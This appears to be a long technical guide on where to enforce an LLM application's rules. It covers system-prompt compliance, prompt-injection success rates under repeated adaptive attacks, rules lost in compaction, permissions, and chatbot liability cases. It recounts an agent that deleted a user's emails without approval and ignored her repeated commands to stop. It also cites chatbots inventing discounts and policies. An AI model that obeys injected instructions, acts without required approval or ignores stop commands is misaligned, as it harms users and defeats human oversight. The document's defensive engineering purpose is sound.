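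Warnings about tool results helped less on average and far less predictably. Mean compliance was 63.4% with no warning, 69.3% with a brief instruction to treat tool results as untrusted, and 76.2% with a detailed warning about prompt injection. Grok 4.20 with reasoning and Nova 2 Lite had almost the same compliance without a warning (31.0% and 31.6%), but the detailed warning raised Grok's to 88.9% and Nova's to only 35.2%.

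The way the injected instruction was presented also changed the results, by 14.8 points on average without a warning and by 7.9 points with the detailed warning. So a warning that works on one test set may do worse against text written differently.

Further training can raise the rates too. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) trained two small open-weight models on 9,544 artificial conflicts, in which the system prompt and the user's message each asked the model to process the other's text. They measured performance under conflict as a fraction of performance without it, using four benchmarks that included IH-Benchmark. The fraction rose by 34.3 percentage points for one model and 19.4 for the other, with little change in performance on ordinary tasks. They did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models,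 so the gains may not apply to a determined opponent.

### From a compliance rate to a number of breaches

If N requests contradict a rule and the model keeps the rule with probability p, the expected number of breaches is N × (1 − p). With 1,000 contradicting requests a day, GPT 5.4's rate of 98.3% would produce about 17 breaches a day, and the mean rate of 84.6% would produce about 154.

N counts only the requests that contradict the rule. If a help desk received 10,000 messages a day and 2% asked for something forbidden, it would have 200 such requests and, at 98.3% compliance, 3 or 4 breaches a day. An architect can estimate the share of forbidden requests from past conversations, and the number of breaches depends on that share as much as on the compliance rate.

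If a rule holds with probability p each time a request contradicts it, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n requests is 1 − pⁿ. When p is 98.3%, that chance passes one half at the 41st request. A team that tests a rule ten times and sees no failure has learned little about how reliable it is, and even a very good model will eventually break most rules if enough requests contradict them.

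These calculations assume that the benchmark rate carries over to the application, and it may not. McCauley and colleagues weighted every category of rule equally, but a real service might face mostly one kind of contradiction. They also wrote their scenarios to create conflicts, whereas real customers often create them unintentionally. Mean compliance with the system prompt's rule was 83.1% when an ordinary-looking request would have required the model to break it, and 85.8% when the request openly asked the model to break it. For Grok 4.20 with reasoning, compliance was 10 points lower for the ordinary-looking requests.

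IH-Benchmark's results are least certain for long conversations, because each of its scenarios has only one user turn. In that benchmark, a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B with reasoning on followed 98.9% of its system prompt rules on language, wording and structure. But the Gemma model of the same size that Kariyappa and Suh tested stopped following its English-only rule as the conversation grew. The two tests differ in other ways, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to length. Still, a chat service whose customers write many messages should expect a lower rate than the benchmark's until it has measured its own.

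### Attackers who try again

An attacker whose request is refused can revise the text and send it again, while a customer usually gives up or asks for something else. For attacks, the chance of success over many attempts therefore matters more than the success rate of a single attempt.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for the company's own Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. About 0.1% of single attempts succeeded. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures, the success rate was 5% to 6%.

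If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% of the time. The measured figure is lower, which seems odd because the attackers were learning as they went. Rounding may explain part of the gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.05% would give 4.9%. But results for other Claude models show the same pattern, and rounding cannot explain it there.

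The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results for that model. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) provides the figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last column below is calculated from the single-attempt rate.

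| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The rows do not form a ranking because they come from different tests, except for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which share a benchmark. In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than they would have if each attempt had been independent. This is probably because some targets resist almost every attack while others are fairly easy to break, so many of the later attempts are wasted on targets that will never break.

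Suppose an attack attempt succeeds 2% of the time against 5% of targets and never against the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.1%, the same as for Opus 4.7. After 100 independent attempts on each target, the attacker has succeeded against 4.3% of all targets, but 87% of the weak ones. The average is reassuring only to a firm whose application is not among the weak 5%, and a firm cannot tell whether that is the case from a supplier's published average.

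How well a model resists injected instructions depends partly on the task. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while in the graphical interface 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. Opus 4.6 also scored 100% against instructions injected through tool results in IH-Benchmark, but those instructions were fixed in advance and the simulated tools were much simpler than a live screen. The score is therefore good evidence that the model resists ordinary stray instructions, but weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who keeps revising the text.

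VentureBeat's later report on Opus 4.8 shows a similar spread. An adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards on, while the success rate against the browser agent was about 31% before safeguards. Opus 5 appears to be much less vulnerable in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the system card, which reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That result covers Anthropic's own software, and a firm that builds a different browser agent around the model may not get the same protection.

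Other companies' models did worse on the benchmark that Anthropic used for Opus 5. Schneier on Security reports an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best of these models, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic chose which benchmark to publish, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

These rates don't cover instructions that arrive through a trusted user. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a harmful task. Claude completed it in 24 of 25 repeats. The model had no contradiction to resolve, because the request came from the person it was supposed to obey.

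The best models now keep most rules, but a determined attacker needs only one failure. Whether these figures are good enough for a given design therefore depends on how much harm one failure would do and whether anyone has a reason to keep trying. For a rule about staying on topic, 17 breaches in 1,000 contradicting requests mean 17 off-topic replies, which few businesses would do much to prevent. For a rule against revealing another customer's records, a single breach may be a serious incident, and a success rate of 5% after 100 low-effort attempts is too high. Anthropic has a commercial interest in praising its models' resistance, yet it says that protection inside the model will never be fully effective and is not enough on its own.

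The rates also have to be measured again for each model. IH-Benchmark did not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and its results for their predecessors are a poor guide because a new release does not always improve on the last. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 when users contradicted the system prompt (97.5% versus 93.1%) but slightly worse when tool results contradicted the user (97.0% versus 100%). Attacks allowed up to 15 attempts succeeded almost as often on GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%) as on GPT-5.5 (20.8%).

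## How prompt rules fail through wording, number and length

A model can break a rule in its system prompt even when nothing in the context window contradicts it. The operator may have worded the rule in a way the model handles badly, or included too many other rules. In a long conversation, the rule may lose its effect, or the application may drop it from the context window. All of these failures can occur in ordinary use, without an attacker.

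### The same rule in other words

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on IFEval, a public test of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a blog post of at least 400 words. A language model wrote nine variants of each prompt. Three reworded it, three added a compatible requirement, and three changed a detail, such as the length to around 450 words. A tested model succeeded only if it passed the original prompt and all nine variants.

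GPT-5 did best of the 46 models, passing 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the groups. Llama 3.3 70B, the best open-weight model, fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and the smallest Qwen model fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Some of this fall is expected, because a model must pass all ten prompts in a group. A model that failed 4.1% of prompts at random would do so only 0.959¹⁰ = 66% of the time, and GPT-5 did better than that. To separate the effect of the variants from random variation between runs, Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times on four open-weight models, at temperature 1. They scored these runs by pass^k, the chance that all k repeated trials of a task succeed. If task i succeeds with probability pᵢ and its trials are independent, its pass^k is pᵢᵏ, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

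The last column below is calculated from the first, as if every prompt had the same chance of success.

| Model | One run | Ten variants all pass | Ten repeats all pass (pass^10) | Ten repeats, if all prompts were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 85.6% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 52.5% | 67.0% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 34.8% | 53.0% | 4% |

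For every model, the variants lowered the pass rate by 12 to 18 points more than the repeats did. A team that reruns the same test messages will therefore overestimate how reliably the model follows its rules. The repeats also passed far more often than the prediction in the last column, because the failures were concentrated on particular prompts.

Most of the variants changed more than the wording, however. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, changed nothing else. They gave models 100 short factual or explanatory requests, each to be answered in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and varied only the sentence that stated the count. Thirteen models took part in the study, nine of them in this comparison:

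| Wording of the rule | Compliance |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 33.8% |

The third wording contains no negative and still lowered the score by 18 points, so negation cannot be the whole problem. Some negative wordings also did well. In a test of eleven models, "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" scored within 3 points of the plain instruction. Misleading wording doesn't explain the results either. Five people all read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" as requiring exactly N words, yet the models' compliance was 12.2 points lower than with the plain instruction.

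Exact word counts are hard for language models, so tests based on them may exaggerate how much wording matters for easier rules. When any answer of 8 to 12 words was acceptable, compliance was 89.4% with the plain wording and 80.6% with the "avoid" wording. Compliance with a rule to use a keyword exactly once fell much further, from 77.4% to 44.3%. For a rule requiring strict JSON, a data format that other programs read, the "avoid" wording did better, with 20.6% compliance against 13.1% for the plain wording. A short positive sentence is thus a reasonable first draft, but an operator should still test it against alternatives. The best wording may also change with the model. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of eleven models on the plain instruction and fifth on "Use no word count except N".

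Wording may be the problem when compliance changes after an edit meant to change only the prompt's style, or when failures cluster around one way of phrasing a request. The direct remedy is to write several versions of an important rule, test them on the same requests and keep the best one.

Dong and colleagues found that adding a general system prompt urging the model to follow instructions did not help. Prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the score on groups of ten by up to 8.2%. A model's stated confidence that it would follow a prompt predicted the outcome little better than guessing.

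Generating several replies and having code select one that passed worked much better. Qwen3-4B with three replies per prompt overtook Llama 3.3 70B with one reply, and the gains levelled off at about twelve replies. More reasoning usually helped, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Selecting replies this way only works for rules that a program can check. Both studies put their rules in the user's message, so compliance may differ when the same wording is in a system prompt.

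### Many rules at once

Suppose a system prompt contains 20 rules and the model follows each one in 99% of replies. If the failures are independent, about 18% of replies (1 − 0.99²⁰) will break at least one rule. To follow all 20 in 99% of replies, the model would have to follow each one about 99.95% of the time.

The failures may not be independent, because one confusing message can lead the model to break several rules at once. If each rule really does hold 99% of the time, the share of replies that break no rule could range from 80%, if no two failures fall in the same reply, to 99%, if all the failures fall in the same replies. The independent case is therefore close to the worst possible.

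That condition is the weaker part of the calculation, because a rule followed 99% of the time when tested alone may be followed less often when it shares a prompt with other rules. Tests by Dong and colleagues give some evidence of this. They added a requirement to some prompts but scored only the original requirements. The additions were compatible with the originals and could be as minor as a blank line between paragraphs. Llama 3.3 70B passed 88.9% of groups containing a prompt and three rewordings, but 80.0% of groups containing a prompt and three versions with an added requirement. GPT-5 passed 90.4% and 86.5%, respectively.

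*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) scored conversations in which each message could contain several requirements. GPT-5 met 88.6% of the individual requirements but met every requirement in a message only 72.9% of the time. The corresponding figures for Mistral Large 3 were 68.3% and 49.7%. A dashboard that reports compliance rule by rule can therefore show high scores even when many replies break at least one rule.

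A company policy combines many rules and applies them to one case after another, so pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of the same kind of case, is more informative than an average success rate. If a refund agent applies the full policy correctly in 90% of trials, its pass^8 could be anywhere between 43% and 90%. It would be 43% (0.9⁸) if every kind of case had a 90% chance of success, and 90% if nine in ten kinds of case always succeeded and the rest always failed.

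If only certain kinds of case fail, repeated trials will reveal them, and the firm can send those cases to a person. If any case can fail, the firm needs a check on every decision. The firm can tell which situation it faces by running each test case eight times, but not by running each one once.

When a prompt has too many rules, each rule usually passes its own test, but whole replies fail, with a different rule broken each time. The losses from added requirements suggest that removing rules should help, but not that a shorter prompt is always better, since Anthropic's long published prompts made some faults in Claude models rarer. An operator can remove one rule at a time, rerun the whole test set, and leave out any rule whose removal changes nothing. Rules for a single task, such as the conditions for a refund, can stay out of the prompt until a customer asks about that task.

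### Rules over a long conversation

Jia and colleagues built the EvolIF benchmark to measure how many turns a model can last as a user's requirements change. A simulated user raises a topic and attaches requirements, such as a format, a length or a tone. In later turns the user adds, changes or drops requirements, moves to a new topic or returns to an old one. Software tracks the requirements in force and checks each reply against them, except for emotion, style and suitability for an age group, which a program cannot check and GPT-4.1 judges instead.

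The simulated user begins with three points of patience. A failed turn costs one point and a fully correct turn restores all three, so the conversation ends after three failures in a row. Ten models went through 150 of these dialogues. Jia and colleagues counted how long each conversation lasted, how many turns were fully correct and the longest unbroken run of correct turns. These are the averages for three of the models:

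| Model | Turns before the end | Fully correct turns | Longest correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

A model that got everything wrong would still last three turns, so Llama's 8.1 is a poorer result than it looks.

GPT-5 failed 27.1% of its turns. If each turn had failed independently with that probability, q, the average conversation would have lasted

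(1 − q³) / (q³(1 − q)) ≈ 68 turns.

It lasted 19.3, so the failures must have clustered. A difficult requirement may have stayed in force from one turn to the next, or the later turns may have been harder. Either way, an operator who sees one failure in a conversation should expect more. Customers will often signal a failure by repeating a request they made several messages earlier.

Length alone may not cause the decline, since Gemma passed nearly all of Kariyappa and Suh's checks in long conversations when the final message was consistent with the system prompt. In EvolIF, the requirements keep changing, and the model has to work out which ones still apply. A help desk assistant with fixed rules might therefore decline less than EvolIF suggests, while an assistant whose customers keep revising an order could decline by a similar amount.

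Jia and colleagues removed the system prompt that explained the task in their main test and reran three models on 50 of the dialogues. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's average conversation shortened from 15.6 turns to 11.0 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 8.9 to 8.2, while Llama 4's lengthened from 7.2 to 7.7. The share of fully correct turns, averaged across dialogues, moved the same way. It fell from 61.5% to 52.2% for Gemini and from 46.3% to 43.3% for DeepSeek, but rose from 35.7% to 37.5% for Llama. With so few dialogues, chance could explain the small changes for DeepSeek and Llama. A system prompt that helps one model may do nothing for another, and a firm can easily run the same comparison on its own application.

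EvolIF also suggests a remedy. Its software keeps its own record of the current requirements, which it needs to score the replies. An ordinary application can keep a similar record of details such as the customer's language, delivery address and latest changes to the order. If the application updates this record after each message and includes it in the next request, the model no longer has to reconstruct the current state from twenty turns of conversation.

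This also repeats the rules close to where the model begins its reply. The evidence that repetition works is indirect. In Kariyappa and Suh's tests, Qwen and Gemma increasingly overlooked a rule as the conversation grew, and repeating the rules might help such models.

### Rules lost in compaction

A context window has a maximum size. When a long task approaches that limit, many applications use compaction, in which a model summarizes the older messages and the application replaces them with the summary. If the summary leaves out a rule, the model no longer receives that rule and can't follow it.

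In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, described an apparent case of this. After weeks of using OpenClaw, an AI agent, on a small test inbox, she gave it access to her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue told it to stop several times from her phone, but it continued until she ran to her Mac mini and killed the processes. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her explanation that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The agent later said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. The Insider's *Директор по поведению ИИ в Meta потеряла более 200 писем*, a Russian-language report, puts the number at more than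 200.

The compaction explanation is Yue's own, and she was not sure it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed something. Compaction also doesn't explain why the commands to stop had no effect, since those were new messages. The agent's apology is weak evidence about the cause. The agent claimed to remember the rule, but Yue had just restated it in the message the agent was answering.

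Other accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while Fortune (2026) quotes a speaker at the Mobile World Congress who said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. The agent's message in Yue's screenshots supports neither version.

Yue's tests had seemed to go well for weeks, but by her account the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so they could not reveal this failure. A trial has to use data of realistic size and run until compaction has happened, preferably several times, because a later summary may lose a rule that an earlier one kept.

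If an agent follows a rule for a long time and then suddenly stops, compaction may have dropped the rule from the summary that replaced the earlier conversation. If the application logs each compaction, an operator can check whether violations begin just after one. The application can also search each new summary for the standing rules before the agent continues.

Shorter prompts and smaller batches of email only postpone compaction. It is safer to keep standing rules out of the text being summarised and send them word for word with every request, as an application can do with its system prompt. The OpenClaw agent reported writing the approval rule into a memory file after the incident. If the application reloads that file after each compaction, the rule will return to the context window, but the model may still break it.

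According to The Insider, unlike other agents, OpenClaw does not require a person's approval before it acts, so Yue's rule existed only as text. An application could instead store her approval as a value in its own code and have the email tool block all deletions until that value is set. Even if compaction removed every mention of the rule, the tool would still block deletions she had not approved.

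## Deciding where each rule is enforced

No simple program can enforce "be polite" the way an email tool can enforce an approval requirement, but a rude reply also does less harm than an emptied inbox. An architect can decide where to enforce most rules by asking how much harm a breach would do and whether a program could check compliance.

### Sorting the requirements

The procedure has four steps:

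1. List every requirement, including those that seem too obvious to write down, such as not showing one customer another's address. Split any requirement that combines several. "Refund faulty goods within 30 days" contains a date, which a program can check, and a fault, which it often can't.
2. Estimate what one breach would cost, and how many breaches could happen before anyone noticed.
3. Ask whether a program could decide if the rule has been kept, using data that neither the model nor the customer can alter.
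4. Assign the rule to an access permission, program code, a person or the system prompt.

An access permission is the strongest choice where it fits, because a model can't disclose a record that its application can't read. If the system must be able to take an action, but only within limits, code should enforce those limits. A person should decide when a mistake would be serious and the question needs judgement. Rules that the firm can tolerate the model breaking can go in the prompt.

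The prompt can also include rules that another system enforces. For example, if the payment service declines refunds above £50, stating that limit in the prompt makes the model less likely to offer a customer an £80 refund that the service will decline.

### A refund assistant that relies on its prompt

The retailer's refund assistant from the earlier example handles 10,000 requests a month. Suppose its first version has the five rules below in its system prompt and no outside controls.

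| Line in the system prompt | What one breach could cost | Where the rule belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Be friendly, and discuss only orders and returns | A curt or off-topic reply | System prompt |
| Refund no more than £50 on an order without approval | £600, if the order was for a £600 television | Code in the payment service |
| Look up only the signed-in customer's orders | A stranger's name, address and purchases | Database permission |
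| Let a manager decide on larger refunds | £600 for a television that the customer broke | A person |
| State the returns policy accurately | A promise the retailer may have to keep | Approved text |

Some of these breaches can happen more than once. If the model can read the whole orders table, repeated breaches of the third rule could, at worst, expose every customer's record.

Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* recounts a Reddit post by an anonymous UK shop owner. According to the post, a customer persuaded the shop's chatbot to give a 25% discount, negotiated it up to 80% and placed an order of more than £8,000. The story is unverified, but a checkout that rejected any discount above a fixed percentage would have blocked such an order at that price.

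### Secrets and permissions in the prompt

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes lists of common software risks. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control.

Credentials don't belong in the prompt. An attacker who extracts a database password from it can use the password elsewhere, without going through the assistant. The code that runs a refund tool can hold the password instead, so that it never enters the context window.

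OWASP also opposes leaving authorisation (deciding who may do what) to the model. It wants those decisions to be deterministic, so that the same request under the same permissions always gets the same answer, and auditable, so that someone can check later why the system allowed it. A payment service can log the order, the amount and the rule that applied, whereas a language model's decisions can vary and its explanation of them is itself generated text. If tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with the least privileges its task requires. The retailer could have one agent for questions about returns, with no access to orders, and another for refunds.

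On this view, disclosure of the prompt is the lesser problem. Suppose a customer gets the assistant to reveal the £50 limit in its instructions. If the payment service enforces the limit, the customer could have found it out anyway by asking for £51. If only the prompt enforces it, hiding the prompt wouldn't have protected the retailer for long, because attackers can work out most of the rules by sending requests and watching the replies.

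OWASP makes the point somewhat less clear with its example of a bank whose chatbot reveals a daily transaction limit of $5,000, which attackers then exceed. Knowing the limit would not let anyone exceed it if the bank's payment code enforced it.

Disclosure can still do harm if the text itself is valuable. A retailer that tells its assistant to offer 20% off to anyone who threatens to leave should expect customers to find out.

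### Models as gatekeepers

*Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, August 2025) tested whether models could guard information when the condition for releasing it was about as simple as possible. GPT-4o wrote 500 scenarios, each with a system prompt that contained a secret, a password and an instruction to reveal the secret only to a user who gave the password. Each scenario included one request with the right password and another with a wrong password or none. A program then searched each reply for the exact text of the secret and the password.

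The seven commercial models, from OpenAI and Google, protected the secret in 99.8% to 100% of requests without the password. They released it in only 82.4% to 95.4% of requests with the correct password, even though the researchers had added an example of the right behaviour to reduce needless refusals.

They also ran the test with text designed to talk the model out of the rule. These are the results for five of the twelve models:

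| Model | Withheld without password | Released with password | Withheld under pressure | Released under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83.4% | 100% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 95.4% | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 94.8% | 40.4% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.4% | 58.4% | 50.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 94.4% | 92.6% | 15.0% | 90.0% |

Under pressure, GPT-4o refused most people who had the password, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in to most people who didn't, so neither would control access reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash also often kept the password out of its reply but included it in the summary of its reasoning, so an application that displays these summaries would reveal the password.

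The perfect scores don't rule out occasional leaks. A model that leaks on 0.6% of requests would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 500 without a leak, and it would leak about 60 times in 10,000. The test also counted a secret as withheld if the model paraphrased it. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

The remedy doesn't depend on the size of the improvement, though. A program that compares two strings won't accept a wrong password or reject a right one. Sam and colleagues recommend checking passwords outside the model and suggest that models should perhaps have no access to confidential information.

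### The same rules outside the prompt

In the retailer's second version, customers sign in through the website before the conversation starts. The application passes the customer number from the login session to the database, which returns only the rows with that number. If the model requests another customer's order, it gets an empty result. The number must come from the session, not from the model's tool call, because the model could put any number in the call.

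The refund tool takes an order number and an amount from the model and looks up everything else. Let p be the price paid, r the total already refunded on the order and a the new amount. The payment service then does one of three things:

- pays if r + a is no more than £50 and no more than p
- holds the payment for a manager if r + a is above £50 but no more than p
- refuses if r + a is more than p.

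The term r is needed because a rule based only on the new amount would let a customer recover the full £600 for the television in twelve refunds of £50. With r included, the second request brings the total to £100 and goes to a manager. A further cap per customer would cover someone who places many small orders.

The manager should see the order record as well as the model's summary, because the summary may be wrong or may repeat something the customer made up. Managers' time also affects where to set the limit. If 2,000 of the 10,000 monthly requests exceed £50 and each takes three minutes to review, managers spend 100 hours a month on reviews. A lower limit exposes less money to the model's mistakes but creates more reviews, and managers who approve too many requests may stop reading them properly.

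Some demand for staff will come from legal requirements rather than the architect's choices. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes a California rule, effective 1 January, that requires businesses to try to connect chatbot customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back.

For the returns policy, the model can choose from passages that the retailer's staff have approved and output only the passage's label. The application then inserts the approved wording. The model may still choose the wrong passage, but it can't invent a 90-day return period. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) gives an example of what can happen when a model writes the wording itself: in April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, a maker of programming software, told customers about a one-device policy that did not exist.

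### Who answers for a chatbot's promises

The limits on payments don't stop the assistant from making false promises, which the firm may have to pay for. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for a flight, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy, set out on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel, so its staff refused a refund.

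Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

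People enforced the refund limit in this case, and it worked, since nobody at Air Canada paid Moffatt voluntarily, but the airline still lost money because of what its chatbot had promised. The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. A retailer that lets its assistant paraphrase the policy shouldn't expect a link underneath to protect it.

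The decision is a limited precedent. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved a language model. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether suitable terms would have protected it.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany went further and treated a chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct. A user had asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, whether the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it wrongly answered yes. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment.

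Aesthetify relied partly on the black box problem, arguing that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could establish what had caused a particular answer. The court replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it, since the company easily corrected the fault after the complaint. The court also thought that a careful company would have foreseen such an obvious question and prevented the false answer before launch. It rejected the argument that consumers know AI makes mistakes, but left open whether a company is responsible for errors that a user provokes with slanted questions.

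The company's own texts, from which the chatbot drew its answers, contained no false claim about the two directors. This may be the most useful detail for an architect, because it shows that a model given accurate documents does not necessarily quote them.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that neither case came from a high-level court and that the German one was open to appeal. The law firm knew of no similar US decision as of June 2026. However, California has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports another German ruling, which held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Search summaries are quite different from a shop's help desk, but the court also rejected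 the defence that users can check for themselves.

UK retailers also have guidance from their regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The CMA names refunds as a use of AI agents and warns businesses that they are responsible if an agent does something illegal. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), they are as responsible for an agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent.

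A chatbot's mistaken offer can cost a company money even if the dispute never reaches court. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* describes a BMW dealer in Toronto whose chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car, when the dealer meant to offer $20,000. The dealer withdrew the offer, then honoured it after the broadcaster CBC got in touch. Its sales manager said the chatbot was only supposed to pass on offers from staff, and that an employee's miscommunication had led it to mistake the customer's loan balance for an offer. Limiting the chatbot to approved text would not have prevented the error if the wrong figure had got into the approved record.

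### Rules that need judgement

Some rules, such as "Don't refund goods that the customer damaged", depend on meaning, and no simple program can decide them. Code can still check whether the order exists, whether the return is in time and how many claims the customer has made this year. The model then judges only whether the customer's account describes a fault. It will sometimes be wrong, but the payment limit keeps the loss from each mistake to at most £50, and a manager judges the expensive cases.

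Rules about what the assistant may promise are harder to enforce, because a wrong statement does damage as soon as the customer relies on it. A program can't reliably tell whether "we'll sort that out for you" commits the retailer to a refund. It also can't always recognise a question about policy, so the approved passages protect the retailer only when the model uses them.

Aesthetify's repair is a realistic example of what firms do. The company instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt* (medical specialist), and added a filter that removed the word from replies. The court accepted that this stopped the false claims, but the fix is crude. The company's website had advertised other doctors who did hold specialist titles, and the filter would presumably suppress true answers about them too. It would also let through a reply that called the directors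 "fully qualified surgeons". A crude filter is still worth having for one damaging claim that customers are likely to ask about, but no list of forbidden words could cover every false promise a shop assistant could make.

A second language model can check the meaning of replies instead of just their words, but it is also a black box and makes its own errors. If the remaining risk is too high, the firm can take the task away from the model. The Toronto dealer did this when it decided that only employees would present buy-back offers.

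### Leaving cheap rules to the prompt

OWASP advises developers to control a model's behaviour with outside systems rather than system prompts where possible. Taken literally, this advice would work badly for rules about tone and subject. Suppose 200 of the refund assistant's 10,000 monthly messages ask for something off-topic, such as help with homework. If the model goes along with 3% of them, roughly the average failure rate for topic rules in IH-Benchmark, it sends six off-topic replies a month. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of the other 9,800 messages would block 98 genuine questions. The filter would also need maintenance, whereas anyone can edit a sentence in the prompt.

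The main argument against leaving low-stakes rules to the system prompt is that firms misjudge which rules are low-stakes. A firm may treat "Offer no discounts" as a matter of sales style, then have a customer hold it to an offer the assistant made. Breaking a rule can also become more harmful later, when the assistant gains a new tool. And each extra rule in the prompt can weaken the others.

These objections justify a stricter test of which failures are acceptable, but not a filter for every rule. The architect can assume that the model breaks the rule every time someone tries to make it, and ask whether the retailer could accept the result. For the topic rule, this means 200 off-topic replies a month, which use a little computing time and perhaps lead to an embarrassing screenshot, so the rule can stay in the prompt. The discount rule fails the test even if the checkout rejects every code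 the model invents, because the customer may still have a written promise.

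## Checking what enters and leaves the model

An architect who moves a rule out of the system prompt usually turns it into a check in the application's code, and a single request may pass through several checks. Suppose a customer tells the retailer's refund assistant that the kettle in order 48213 arrived broken. The application screens the message, looks up the order, marks the text that came from outsiders and sends everything to the model, which proposes a refund of £35. Software then checks the proposal's form, its contents and whether it matches what the customer asked for. The application pays the refund and releases the reply only after these checks.

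### Screening the input

Some of the first checks are simple. Code can reject a message that is far too long, or mask a card number before it reaches the model. Code can also search for phrases common in prompt injections, but attackers can word an instruction in many ways. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which presents the prompt-shield filter, reports that fixed patterns catch at most 35% to 45% of subtle injections hidden in outside content.

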